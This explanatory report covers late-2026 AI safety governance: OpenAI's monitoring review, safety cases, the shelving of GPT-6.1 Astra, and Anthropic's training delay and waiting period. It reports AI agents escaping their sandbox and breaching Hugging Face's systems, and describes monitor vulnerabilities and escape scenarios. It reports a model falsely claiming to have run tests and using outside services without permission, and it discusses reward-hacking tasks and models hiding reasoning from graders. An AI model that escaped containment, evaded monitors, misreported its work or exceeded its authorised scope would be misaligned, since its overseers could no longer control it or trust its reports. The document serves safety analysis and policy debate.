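METR and Redwood Research, two nonprofits that study AI safety, have examined part of this system. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, each sent one researcher to OpenAI between 21 July and 11 August. The researchers had access to internal code, documents and some technical staff. OpenAI escorted them on site and lent them devices that had to stay in the building.

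They found several new vulnerabilities, one of which could have left hundreds of an agent's actions unmonitored. This is a reason not to expect monitors to make up for a weak sandbox. However, they assessed the monitoring as it stood on 21 July or earlier, before OpenAI had done most of the rebuilding, so their review can't establish whether the new monitors have similar faults.

OpenAI received a 61-page report from the review, but METR and Redwood agreed to publish only a broad summary, which OpenAI could redact. They could not independently disclose what OpenAI removed, but they expect future evaluations to be more transparent.

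Most of the other claims rest on OpenAI's word:

| Claim | Who has checked it |
|---|---|
| OpenAI has fixed the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards | OpenAI. METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes by 22 October |
| The new monitors would have caught the July incident early | OpenAI, in a reconstruction with no published independent validation |
| The protections were good enough to resume training on 1 October | OpenAI, using its own red team |
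| A stop order takes effect within 35 seconds | OpenAI |
| Monitoring costs about 20% of the inference it covers | OpenAI, as an estimate |

OpenAI replayed the agents' recorded behaviour from the July incident with its new monitors running. The monitors raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents first left their environment, more than 30 hours before the breach of Hugging Face's systems in the real incident. OpenAI expanded the monitoring because of that incident, so a good result on the same case is weak evidence of how it would handle a different one. The September detection is better evidence because it happened during real training and was not staged, though the account of it also comes from OpenAI.

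One result of the red-teaming does have outside support. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that after OpenAI disclosed a flaw in widely used software, the project behind it released corrected versions and published a record of the problem. So the agents found at least one real flaw that mattered well beyond OpenAI. An outside team would need access to the rebuilt environment to investigate how many flaws the agents missed.

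## Safety cases and the shelved release of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI restarted its frontier training in October 2026 partly because its red team had found no easy way to leave the new environment unnoticed. That result supports the decision only if several other claims are true, such as that the red team was at least as good at finding flaws as the model would become during training. A safety case puts all these claims in one document, with the evidence for each, so that reviewers can see what the decision depends on.

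In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) describe safety cases as defensible arguments that a system is "acceptably safe to deploy in a given context". Somebody has to decide how much risk is acceptable, and a case that was sound in one context may be worthless in another. For example, a good case for releasing a chatbot does little to justify giving the same model a company's passwords. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) covers decisions about development, including training and fine-tuning, as well as release.

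### Claims, arguments and evidence

Engineers usually draw a safety case as a tree. The main claim is at the top, and below it are smaller claims that would together make it true. They keep dividing claims until they can support each one with evidence, such as a test result or a calculation. At every level they also need an argument for why the claims or evidence below are enough to support the claim above. If a test shows that a pump works at 200 degrees, they have to argue that the pump will never get hotter than that.

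*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli et al., 2024) notes that companies in six British industries present safety evidence in this way. The method failed in 2006, when a Nimrod, a British military patrol aircraft, crashed in Afghanistan despite having a safety case. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who investigated, proposed replacing safety cases with "risk cases" to focus reviewers on how an aircraft could fail. People who set out to show that something is safe may overlook dangers, and a reviewer who reads only their document may not notice.

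Clymer and colleagues wrote one of the first detailed frameworks for applying safety cases to advanced AI. A developer begins by describing the AI systems, the software and people around them, and the setting in which they will work. It lists the outcomes it considers unacceptable and justifies its assumptions about the setting. Then it divides this larger system into parts and estimates how likely each part is to cause one of those outcomes, alone or in combination with others. The case succeeds if the total chance of catastrophe over a stated period is below an agreed limit. The paper gives 0.1% as an example and recommends lower limits for worse outcomes.

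The developer can use four kinds of argument:

- Inability: the system could not cause the harm even if nobody restricted it.
- Control: the system might cause the harm if it were free to, but the safeguards around it prevent this.
- Trustworthiness: the system could cause the harm but will not, because it reliably behaves as its developers intend.
- Deference: AI advisers whose judgement is at least as credible as that of human experts say that the system is safe.

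Clymer and colleagues expect developers to move down this list as systems become more capable. OpenAI has already taken the first step. Its *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) still relied on inability, saying that even without safeguards the company's best models could not yet pose severe risks in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Less than 16 months later, OpenAI concluded that Astra might have reached the company's highest level of concern for cybersecurity. OpenAI now depends mostly on control during training.

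The later kinds are harder to establish. A trustworthiness argument has to rule out both misbehavior on rare inputs that the tests missed and a model that behaves well only until it has an opportunity to misbehave. Clymer and colleagues rated 16 example arguments by how soon developers could use them, how much confidence they could give and how well they would work for very powerful systems, and none received full marks on all three.

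### A case for one training run

Suppose a company wants to train a model with code tools for six weeks in an offline environment. Its main claim is that the training is very unlikely to harm anyone outside the company. Three sub-claims support this.

| Sub-claim | Evidence | A finding that would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The model will seldom try to leave the environment | Staff reviewed the training tasks for any that reward cheating, and earlier versions rarely tried to leave in tests | Many of the tasks turn out to reward guessing passwords |
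| If it tries, it will almost certainly fail | A red team used the latest saved version of the model, with access to the source code, and found no way out | The model learns to solve security problems that the red team's version could not |
| If it gets out, staff will stop it before it does harm | Monitors caught 95 of 100 staged escapes, and staff halted the run in time after each alert | During the real run, nobody answers an urgent alert for two hours |

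Outsiders are harmed only if the model tries to leave, succeeds, and staff fail to stop it in time. Suppose the company estimates a 10% chance of a serious attempt, a 2% chance that an attempt succeeds, and a 5% chance that staff then fail to stop the model. The combined chance is 0.1 × 0.02 × 0.05, or 0.01%, well below a limit of 0.1%.

In the fourth week, the model begins to solve security problems that the red team's version could not. The company based its 2% estimate on that weaker version, so it no longer has reason to believe the figure, though the new ability doesn't show that the model can escape. If a new estimate is 30%, and the improved model would also get past the monitors and staff 20% of the time, the total becomes 0.6%, six times the limit. The company has to stop until a red team has tried again with the newer version.

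These numbers are invented, and a real company's would also be partly guesswork, since nobody trains the same model hundreds of times to count the escapes. The tree is still useful without them, because the company has written down in advance which discovery would end the run. This makes continuing the run a safety step in the strict sense.

### What OpenAI wants before a training run continues

On 28 September 2026, three days before it restarted training, OpenAI published guidelines titled *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. The company writes that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier RL run. Ideally this would amount to a full safety case, which OpenAI calls an "aspirational north star". It doubts that safety cases for AI can yet be as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability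 brings unprecedented complexity.

The team in charge of a run has to cover alignment training, containment and monitoring. For alignment training, people and AI agents search the training tasks for faults that a model could exploit to get a high score. The team also measures whether the model recognises tests, and sets a level at which the run must stop. The Indian Express reports that the automated graders should not see the model's step-by-step reasoning. If they did, the model could learn to hide thoughts that lower its score, and the monitors depend on reading those thoughts.

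To test containment, red teams attack the sandbox using saved versions of the model from the run, much as in the invented example. They also attack every service the model can reach, including the store of saved web pages. Staff record what agents do in a form that nobody can alter later, which protects the evidence even if the containment fails. The monitoring has to catch nearly all known kinds of misbehaviour, even if that means accepting false alarms.

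As 卜 explains in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, on a Chinese financial news site, another member of staff then reviews the safety case for flaws, estimates the risk separately and writes a dissent report. The training team has to respond to the report. The case then goes to senior leaders, including a head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, any of whom can veto the run. If someone later finds a problem that could invalidate the case, such as a new security flaw, OpenAI has to start a prepared plan for pausing every affected run.

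If the main danger is commercial pressure, giving each reviewer a veto is better than a majority vote, because a single reviewer who resists the pressure can block approval. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, the research leaders in charge of a run are also judged on its safety case in their performance reviews. This gives them a reason to take the case seriously, but their veto may be a weaker safeguard than the others because they are presumably judged on the run's success as well.

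After a serious incident, OpenAI wants researchers to look for the cause by experiment, for instance by removing part of the training to see whether the behaviour disappears. It would tell affected outsiders as soon as possible and publish its findings. IT之家 adds that developers should be able to trace where a misaligned model's output went, since the company may have used that model to produce training data or grade other models.

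Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the blog thezvi, thinks that doing all this would put OpenAI far ahead of present practice but still would not produce an adequate safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He worries about building the case from a list of known risks, which is also how older safety cases went wrong according to Haddon-Cave and Clymer. He would count an attempt at misbehaviour as an incident even if a safeguard blocked it or the model gave up for tactical reasons. This seems right for a company that relies on control, because a blocked attempt shows that the containment worked but also raises the estimate of how often the model will try.

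### Capability thresholds and stage reviews

The September guidelines cover only RL training. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, whose second version dates from April 2025, covers release and dangerous abilities that appear during development. It deals with severe harm, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It sets two thresholds in each of three areas.

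| Area | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | The model gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat | It enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can complete the whole process without people |
| Cybersecurity | It removes obstacles to large-scale attacks, for example by automating them against reasonably well-defended targets | It can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or carry out new kinds of attack when given only a goal |
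| AI self-improvement | It helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant | It can automate AI research fully, for example by producing a new generation of model in a fifth of the time this took in 2024, for several months |

Under the framework, OpenAI needs adequate safeguards before it releases a model that reaches High, and suitable security while it develops the model. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI also needs safeguards against severe harm during development, even if it doesn't plan to release the model. It must halt further development until it has specified what would be adequate at that level.

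OpenAI applied the Critical rule less absolutely than it sounds. When Astra seemed likely to qualify as Critical, the company strengthened its safeguards and halted only part of the work. It held back its largest run, but Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that some Astra training and testing already met the new security standards.

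The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of senior staff, reviews the evidence about a model's abilities and safeguards and makes a recommendation. OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject it, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the decision. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI says it may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and check that the adjustment did not meaningfully add to the overall danger. As with Bowman's audits, the safeguards could therefore weaken when rivals become careless, which is when people need them most.

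In November 2026, OpenAI described how a model moves from sandboxed research to use by employees and then to public release. The model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before each move. Part of the review covers how easily monitors can detect misbehaviour, because a model is easier to supervise if it writes down its intention to cheat.

By then OpenAI was also listing safety cases among the processes it had introduced, seven weeks after calling them an aspiration. The two statements are compatible, since OpenAI had said in September that it was working towards safety cases gradually, but they don't show how close its current documents come to the standard of a nuclear power station's safety case.

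### Why OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, little more than a month after GPT-6 Astra, but cancelled the release at the end of September. In a Wall Street Journal interview quoted on thezvi, Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the new model did worse than its predecessor in two areas.

One problem was deception, because the model did not always tell users honestly what it had done. For example, it might have said it had run a set of tests a user asked for when it had not. The other was what OpenAI calls scope authorisation. The model would go ahead with a task without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools and services even where this might be unsafe. OpenAI said that GPT-6.1 Astra was a separate case from the models whose training it had just paused.

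OpenAI hopes to develop future versions of GPT-6 by putting the same base model, the network before the later training, through further RL. This is close to Bowman's loop of finding a fault, rewinding and retraining. The plan makes sense if the fault came from the later training, and OpenAI has some reason to think so if GPT-6 Astra came from a similar base. It also carries the selection risk that Bowman describes.

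There is a good case that this check worked. OpenAI tested the model before release and shelved it after it did badly. The company gave up a new product when, in Mowshowitz's view, Anthropic had the strongest model on sale. The small step from GPT-6 to GPT-6.1 also helped, because the two models were similar enough to compare meaningfully and customers could keep using the older one.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told CNBC that decisions like shelving Astra were part of the normal course of business, and that the model would not have been good for users. Few customers want an assistant that lies about its work or uses services they have not approved, so a company with no interest in safety might have made the same choice. In November, however, OpenAI cited the model as an example of holding back a release when it needs more time to meet its safety standards.

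The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra was probably both a safety check and a product decision. Both motives favored shelving the model, which limits how much anyone can learn from the decision. Stronger evidence would come from how the developer handled a model that customers loved but that failed a test for behavior they would never notice, such as sabotaging safety research. The developer also gave up fairly little, because GPT-6 Astra was less than a month old and the base model kept its value.

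It is also unclear whether the decision was a safety step in the strict sense. Jain compared the model with the previous one, and OpenAI has not said publicly what score would have been good enough. Clymer and colleagues cite a hard standard from aviation: a navigation system must fix an aircraft's position to within 10 nautical miles with a stated reliability. "No worse than the last model" is a weaker standard. If a model exceeds its authority in one task in 10,000, and its successor does so at the same rate but handles ten times as many tasks, the successor will pass but cause ten times as many incidents.

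The Preparedness thresholds alone would not have caught the problem, because they measure what a model can do. GPT-6.1 Astra failed on how it tends to behave, and a model can become less honest without getting better at cyberattacks. A developer needs to check both capabilities and behavior before each step.

### Who judges the case

Under these arrangements, OpenAI writes the safety case, appoints the person who argues against it and employs everyone with a veto. Clymer and colleagues had recommended a tougher process for regulators, in which outside experts write a risk case and the regulator weighs it against the developer's safety case, as in a trial. They wanted at least as much expert effort to go into the risk case as into the safety case. A dissent report by an OpenAI employee serves some of the same purpose, but the employee depends on the company for a salary and information.

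This objection became more pointed when OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers around the start of October. One of them, Jasmine Wang, had co-led the company's work on safety cases. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to the company's oversight bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni say they acted within the working norms of the time. They warn that employees who cannot tell where the limits are will be afraid to raise problems or work closely with outside experts. OpenAI replied that the three had broken clear policies on sensitive information and that their safety concerns had nothing to do with the dismissals, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*.

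Outsiders can't settle that dispute from the public statements. But a system of internal dissent depends heavily on what staff believe will happen to them. If the dismissals make the next person asked to write a dissent report more cautious, the report will be weaker, whether or not OpenAI had good grounds.

OpenAI's defenders can point out that its managers do not have the final say on everything, because the Safety and Security Committee belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that oversees the company. Not For Private Gain (2026), which criticizes OpenAI's restructuring, calls safety decisions the one narrow area where the nonprofit kept total control. It also observes that employees made many of the safety decisions at each step of the July incident, and concludes that the nonprofit must answer for those decisions. But the committee cannot oversee what does not reach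 it, and OpenAI's November account says only that reviews "may" go to the Safety Advisory Group and the committee.

Letting developers write their own safety cases is practical because nobody else knows the systems well enough. Operators in older industries do the same, and their regulators assess the result, but OpenAI has no assessor with comparable authority. A lawsuit can examine safety claims only after the event, and California's attorney general has now brought one against the company. It claims that 80 incidents show a loss of control and a culture that puts growth before safety, as ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports.

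The most substantial reply so far is OpenAI's agreement with four outside organisations, announced on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research will send six people for four months to examine four claims: that training did not reward models for subverting their developers' intentions, that strong tests do not provoke such behaviour, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. These claims are in effect four branches of a safety case, and Apollo will provide an outside check on the evidence for them. METR will search OpenAI's largest RL run for misbehaviour that the company's own tests and monitors may have missed. Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers. Transluce will judge how good the company's alignment tests are and what they leave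 out.

Apollo can publish unfavourable findings, but OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions. Apollo can use what employees say only if OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though Apollo may disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm something. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz welcomes the four choices but objects that the assessors cannot read the company's Slack messages and that none will check whether OpenAI keeps its safety commitments. He and the three dismissed researchers consider this well short of the employee-level access that Altman promised in September.

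Transluce and OpenAI plan to continue working together for about eight weeks in early 2027, when Transluce would also learn how test results affect decisions to release a model. An outsider could then begin to judge whether a decision like shelving GPT-6.1 Astra was made for safety or commercial reasons. But in its first assessment, Transluce is not allowed to disclose results publicly for models that OpenAI uses only internally. If that condition stays in force, it could cover GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model never went on sale.

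## Anthropic's delayed training run and waiting period

Anthropic delayed its next model before training had begun, whereas OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after testing it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, discussed the delay in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), along with a waiting period for new models and an outline for a federal law. The measures come with dates and numbers of days, so others can estimate how much speed Anthropic gave up.

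### What Anthropic announced

Anthropic postponed the start of the model's pretraining from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. It wanted the time to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that would give a thief the model itself. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself*, Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision and that the company would wait longer if it was not satisfied with its progress by January.

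According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, Anthropic moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was to move more than 100 others, including people who led capabilities work. It also fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. That total reflects effort, but it doesn't measure how many of the issues a thief could have used.

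Anthropic also adopted a waiting period. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research meant to make future models more capable. Safety work is exempt. Amodei wants Congress to make every frontier company wait longer, 60 to 90 days at first, and to let a qualified agency extend the period. He presents Anthropic's own measures as experiments, not permanent commitments.

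The wait limits recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors, which then do the same. Companies already use AI models to write code and filter training data. In the most extreme case, a model would build its successor without human involvement. Amodei thinks current models cannot do this but may be able to soon. In November METR reported that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI.

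Amodei had made the general case for slowing down in September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He wrote that AI's growing ability to build the next generation had greatly sped up progress since about the summer. The attack on Hugging Face also alarmed him. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, an equally misaligned but more capable swarm of agents could take over the entire internet. He argued that "an extra year or two" before models reached critical abilities would greatly reduce the danger, provided companies spent the time on alignment.

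Amodei thought the pause proposed in 2023 made little sense because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous ones. He compares studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks extra time is most valuable once there is a capable system to study. Kosoy would have stopped capability research well before that point.

### How much a wait slows improvement

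Suppose each model helps to build the next, and a new one is ready 60 days after its predecessor starts work. That gives about six cycles a year. If all work stops for w days after each model is trained, a cycle takes 60 + w days, and the number of cycles per year falls by a fraction w / (60 + w). The last column of the table assumes that each new model makes research 20% faster.

| Wait | Days per cycle | Cycles a year | Reduction in cycles | Speed of research after a year |
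|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 6.1 | None | 3.0 times the starting speed |
| 14 days | 74 | 4.9 | 19% | 2.5 times |
| 60 days | 120 | 3.0 | 50% | 1.7 times |
| 90 days | 150 | 2.4 | 60% | 1.6 times |

The 60 days and the 20% are illustrative. A fixed wait slows development proportionally more as cycles get shorter. If AI cut the time needed to build a model to 14 days, a 14-day wait would halve the number of cycles. Even if building a model took no time, a 14-day wait would allow at most 26 cycles a year, and a 90-day wait about four. Amodei compares the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor. The comparison fits in this respect, because the wait does little to slow progress when cycles are long but would hold back a runaway acceleration.

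However, the reductions in the table are upper bounds, because staff continue their research with the previous model during the wait. If the new model would make them 20% faster, they do as much in 14 days with the old model as they would in 11.7 days with the new one. A 14-day wait therefore delays research by 2.3 days per cycle, and the number of cycles falls by less than 4% instead of 19%. A 60-day wait delays it by 10 days per cycle, and the number of cycles falls by 14% instead of 50%.

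More generally, if the new model makes research r times as fast as the old one did, and the wait is shorter than the cycle, each wait costs

w × (1 − 1/r) days.

When r is 2, half of the wait is lost. The rule therefore slows a developer most after a large jump in ability, which is also when people most need time to study the new model.

*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) reports similar results from a more detailed simulation, which used a model of AI progress built by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In the simulation, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project estimates the delays to two earlier milestones. He estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation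 of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. A 14-day wait, kept up throughout, would delay them by about two weeks and four weeks respectively.

These results come from the same group's modelling, so their agreement does not independently confirm them. Lifland also warns that each figure is the middle of a very wide range. He generously assumed that the longer wait would begin in January 2027 and cover every small improvement to a model.

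Gould and Bostock conclude that Amodei's proposals would not provide the extra year or two he asked for in September. That seems right if only the waits are counted. He also wants an agency to block models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety, but he doesn't say what the thresholds should be, so nobody can yet calculate how much time they would add.

In Lifland's model, the six-week delay to pretraining postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks this is a slight underestimate. Amodei acknowledges that smaller-scale research has continued and will make up some of the lost time, but by no means all of it, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). When the run starts in January, Anthropic can use whatever its researchers have learned since November.

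A delay can be worthwhile even if it barely changes when dangerous AI arrives. Someone who stole a frontier model's weights would have a finished system and no obligation to wait before using it. Anthropic now trains its sensitive models on isolated groups of computers to make theft harder. Whether the six-week delay was worthwhile depends mainly on how well such protections work.

### Counting days and passing checks

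The waiting period commits Anthropic to a number of days rather than a result, so it is not strictly a safety step. If tests are inconclusive on the fourteenth day, the rule no longer prevents the model from helping to build its successor. The delay to pretraining does depend on a result, since Anthropic will extend it if progress is unsatisfactory, but the company decides what counts as satisfactory.

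Two weeks may also be too short to find the worst problems. In *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (2026), LessWrong user annawang proposes a legally required wait that starts at 10 days and could rise to 90. She expects more capable models to have faults that take longer to appear, for instance in long tasks, in large groups of agents or in agents with memory. Anthropic's experience also suggests that problems can take longer to find, as it did not identify an incident from January until August 2026.

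The exemption for safety work is reasonable, because without it the wait would delay the research it is supposed to make time for. But some work improves both safety and capabilities. Suppose the new model spends its first two weeks looking for training tasks that reward cheating, a fault Anthropic found in about half of the computer-use tasks it had given Mythos 5.1. Removing those tasks should make the next model better aligned, and also more capable, because it will spend its training learning to do tasks properly. Staff could honestly call this safety work. If half of a new model's usual contribution fell under the exemption, the 2.3 days lost in the earlier example would shrink to about one.

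Somebody also has to decide which models advance the frontier. A company that trained a series of models, each only slightly better than the last, might never trigger the rule, even though the incremental strategy recommends small steps. The LessWrong proposal therefore compares each new version with the last one that completed its waiting period, so that small gains add up until the rule applies.

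### Whether outsiders can verify the delay

*Same Song, New Ticker*, a hostile blog post by Tech Trenches, asks how anyone outside Anthropic would know that a pause had happened, since outsiders never saw the original November date and won't see when pretraining starts. The blogger makes the same complaint about the 14-day rule, because Anthropic itself decides what counts as capabilities work and what counts as safety work.

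The best evidence that the delay is real is the share prospectus Anthropic filed on 26 October, before it sold shares to the public. In it, the company disclosed that it had recently chosen to delay pretraining a new base model by more than a month to protect its weights. A false statement in a prospectus would carry legal risk, and the blogger accepts that Anthropic did postpone something. However, the filing does not show that November was a realistic start date. If that date was optimistic, Anthropic gave up less time than it appears.

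An auditor could check a waiting period more easily than a change of plan. Under the LessWrong proposal, the developer would send the auditor a hash of each version of the model before using it internally for anything except safety tests. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from the exact weights, and in practice any change to the weights produces a different one. The auditor could later compare the model that staff were using with the registered hash and count the days. This would prove when a version existed, but someone would need to see what the model had been doing to confirm that nobody had used it for forbidden research in the meantime.

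Amodei proposes embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with roughly the access of an employee. He takes the idea from banking, where regulators sometimes place supervisors among a bank's staff. Anthropic committed to this in September, without waiting for its competitors, and agreed in October that METR would assess its models and safety practices. The evaluators are supposed to verify that the company keeps its commitments, report incidents, and examine both its training process and its finished models.

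In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz calls the commitment excellent but writes that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has given evaluators the full access it promised, partly to protect trade secrets. He also doubts that written risk assessments would constrain a company that wanted to get around them. An evaluator who can read the logs of a model's work is much better placed to enforce a 14-day wait than one who can read only the company's summary.

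### The price of waiting alone

According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is about half of a three-month lead. Lifland's estimate of two or three days is compatible with this because it concerns the arrival of dangerous capabilities. A company can lose customers to a rival when its model is late, even if the research behind the model has hardly slowed.

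Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that safety measures could slow its gains in capability relative to competitors and reduce revenue. Amodei has also written that holding back Mythos from February to June probably erased much of the company's several-month lead. That delay was longer than the new one and is better evidence that Anthropic will accept a commercial loss, although the estimate of the loss is Amodei's own.

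Competitors kept releasing models during this period. Google released four frontier models in its Gemini 4 series between mid-October and 18 November, and claims that the last of them ranks first on an index of coding agents. Anthropic also released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after the September essay, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. The Tech Trenches blogger points out that the products that would earn money that quarter arrived on time. The blogger says the delays were to a training run that nobody outside the company can see and to the general release of some newer models, which Anthropic is holding back until it is better at detecting misuse.

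The short wait should set Anthropic back much less than the delay. Suppose a rival goes through six 60-day cycles without waiting. A company that stopped all work for 14 days in each cycle would finish six cycles 84 days later than the rival. If it kept working with its older model, at the speeds assumed above, it would finish only 14 days later. Continuing to work this way weakens the wait but also makes it practical for one company acting alone. A 60-day wait would leave the company 60 days behind, which helps to explain why Amodei wants a law before anyone adopts the longer version.

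Amodei also has a strategic reason not to fall too far behind. He hopes for a "race to the top", in which a successful company makes responsible practices attractive and others copy them. He asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice attracted them to Anthropic, and says those companies then usually become much more interested in it. He admits that the leading company has the most influence of this kind but also speeds up the field by leading, and adds that the approach still works to some extent from behind. Mowshowitz responds that if a company can set an example from second place, the need for influence is a weaker reason to stay in front.

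In February 2026, Anthropic had rewritten its Responsible Scaling Policy and dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Transformer reported at the time that the company would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. A company with a large lead loses the least by pausing. A close race puts more pressure on a company to neglect its checks, yet the new policy allows Anthropic to continue in that situation. The delay of its next model was therefore a decision about this case, and it gives little assurance that Anthropic would do the same again from a weaker position.

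Olle Häggström finds the 14-day offer almost absurdly small. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he assumes that six more generations of Claude will pass before Anthropic loses the ability to stop its AI, and that no progress happens during the waits. Six 14-day waits would give humanity 84 more days. The simulation gives a delay of 37 days, though to a somewhat different endpoint, which suggests that even 84 is too high. Häggström thinks that a company on course to destroy the world should stop, whatever its competitors do.

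Amodei replies that stopping AI development is neither feasible nor desirable. He does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, expects the technology to bring great benefits and believes that people can build it safely. If Anthropic came to believe otherwise, he writes, it would stop. Mowshowitz objects that Amodei gives no reason to think the company would recognise when to stop. He also asks whether Amodei would favour an indefinite pause if every relevant country and company joined it, and argues that if he would not, the behaviour of rivals is not his real reason for continuing.

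### Limits that would bind everyone

On 22 November, eight days before Amodei's essay appeared, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a different kind of limit. Developers would agree not to exceed a set level of capability until researchers had reached a stated milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) reports that his example of a milestone was a successor to the monitors that read a model's written reasoning.

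The level would depend partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. If the model gives probability pᵢ to the token that actually comes next at position i, then over N tokens

log-perplexity = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N).

A lower score means better predictions. On part of OpenAI's internal code, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. OpenAI's models began to solve open problems in mathematics once they reached about 0.76. If these are natural logarithms, the three scores correspond to typical probabilities of 37%, 40% and 47% for the correct next token. Pachocki expects further large changes in ability at 0.68 to 0.70, which would be about 50%. Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026) notes that this range is a forecast, not his proposed limit.

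Pachocki's proposal has the form of a true safety step, with a limit and a condition that developers would agree on in advance. But he did not name the first limit or say when it should take effect, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*. He also says the measure has problems, since companies test on different data and a model that reasons step by step can become more capable without lowering its perplexity. A developer could therefore keep its base model within the limit and still make the finished system much more dangerous through RL, so he wants to use other measurements as well.

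Reuters' *OpenAI backs common AI development limits with ‘perplexity’ as key safety metric* reports that Sam Altman supported the plan. A few hours after Amodei's November essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed flexible limits on how far a superintelligence could exceed human intelligence. Such support commits a company to little until the limits are given as numbers. According to Parekh (2026), in *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’*, the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind had publicly agreed with Amodei's September essay within a day, and Google then released its four models.

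Amodei accepts that voluntary measures are not enough, because one company that refuses to take part could endanger everyone. He wants binding rules for frontier companies only, like those for aircraft and medicines. The government could block a training run, internal use or a release if it posed an unacceptable risk to the public. Lifland supports that power but would rather limit the computing power companies may spend on AI research. Officials can count processors more easily than they can judge whether a model is safe enough. But more efficient training methods would let companies build more capable models within the same limit.

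Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, objects that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but never discusses aligning the officials who could switch it off. He also expects the largest companies, which can afford many lawyers, to write the rules and keep newcomers out. Amodei's exemption for smaller companies partly answers the second objection, though a newcomer would lose it on reaching the frontier. Amodei also wants a defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. How well that would restrain officials depends on details that his outline leaves to Congress.

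Tech Trenches also sees self-interest in the timing. Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November and published the essay eleven days later. The shares rose about 7% that morning, but a major index added the stock the same day, which forced some funds to buy it. The rise is therefore weak evidence of what investors thought of the delay. A legally required wait would also benefit Anthropic commercially by removing the disadvantage of waiting alone, but any company that wanted to be careful would need the same protection.

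### Washington, Beijing and the size of the lead

President Trump opposes broad restrictions on AI development. Democrats won control of Congress in November and may press for stricter rules, and some lawmakers are discussing a Senate committee devoted to AI. The White House has taken smaller steps that Amodei welcomes. Its voluntary accord with leading companies encourages measures similar to embedded evaluators, and it has agreed with China on a hotline for reporting incidents. Parekh concluded that "Washington and Beijing pass" on the September essay's central request, which was to slow down.

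Amodei wrote in September that if democracies slow down by more than their lead over China, Chinese projects will overtake them. In November he put that lead at rarely more than 6 to 12 months. By his own figures, slowing down could gain at most about a year, the bottom of the range he had asked for, unless the lead grew or China slowed down too.

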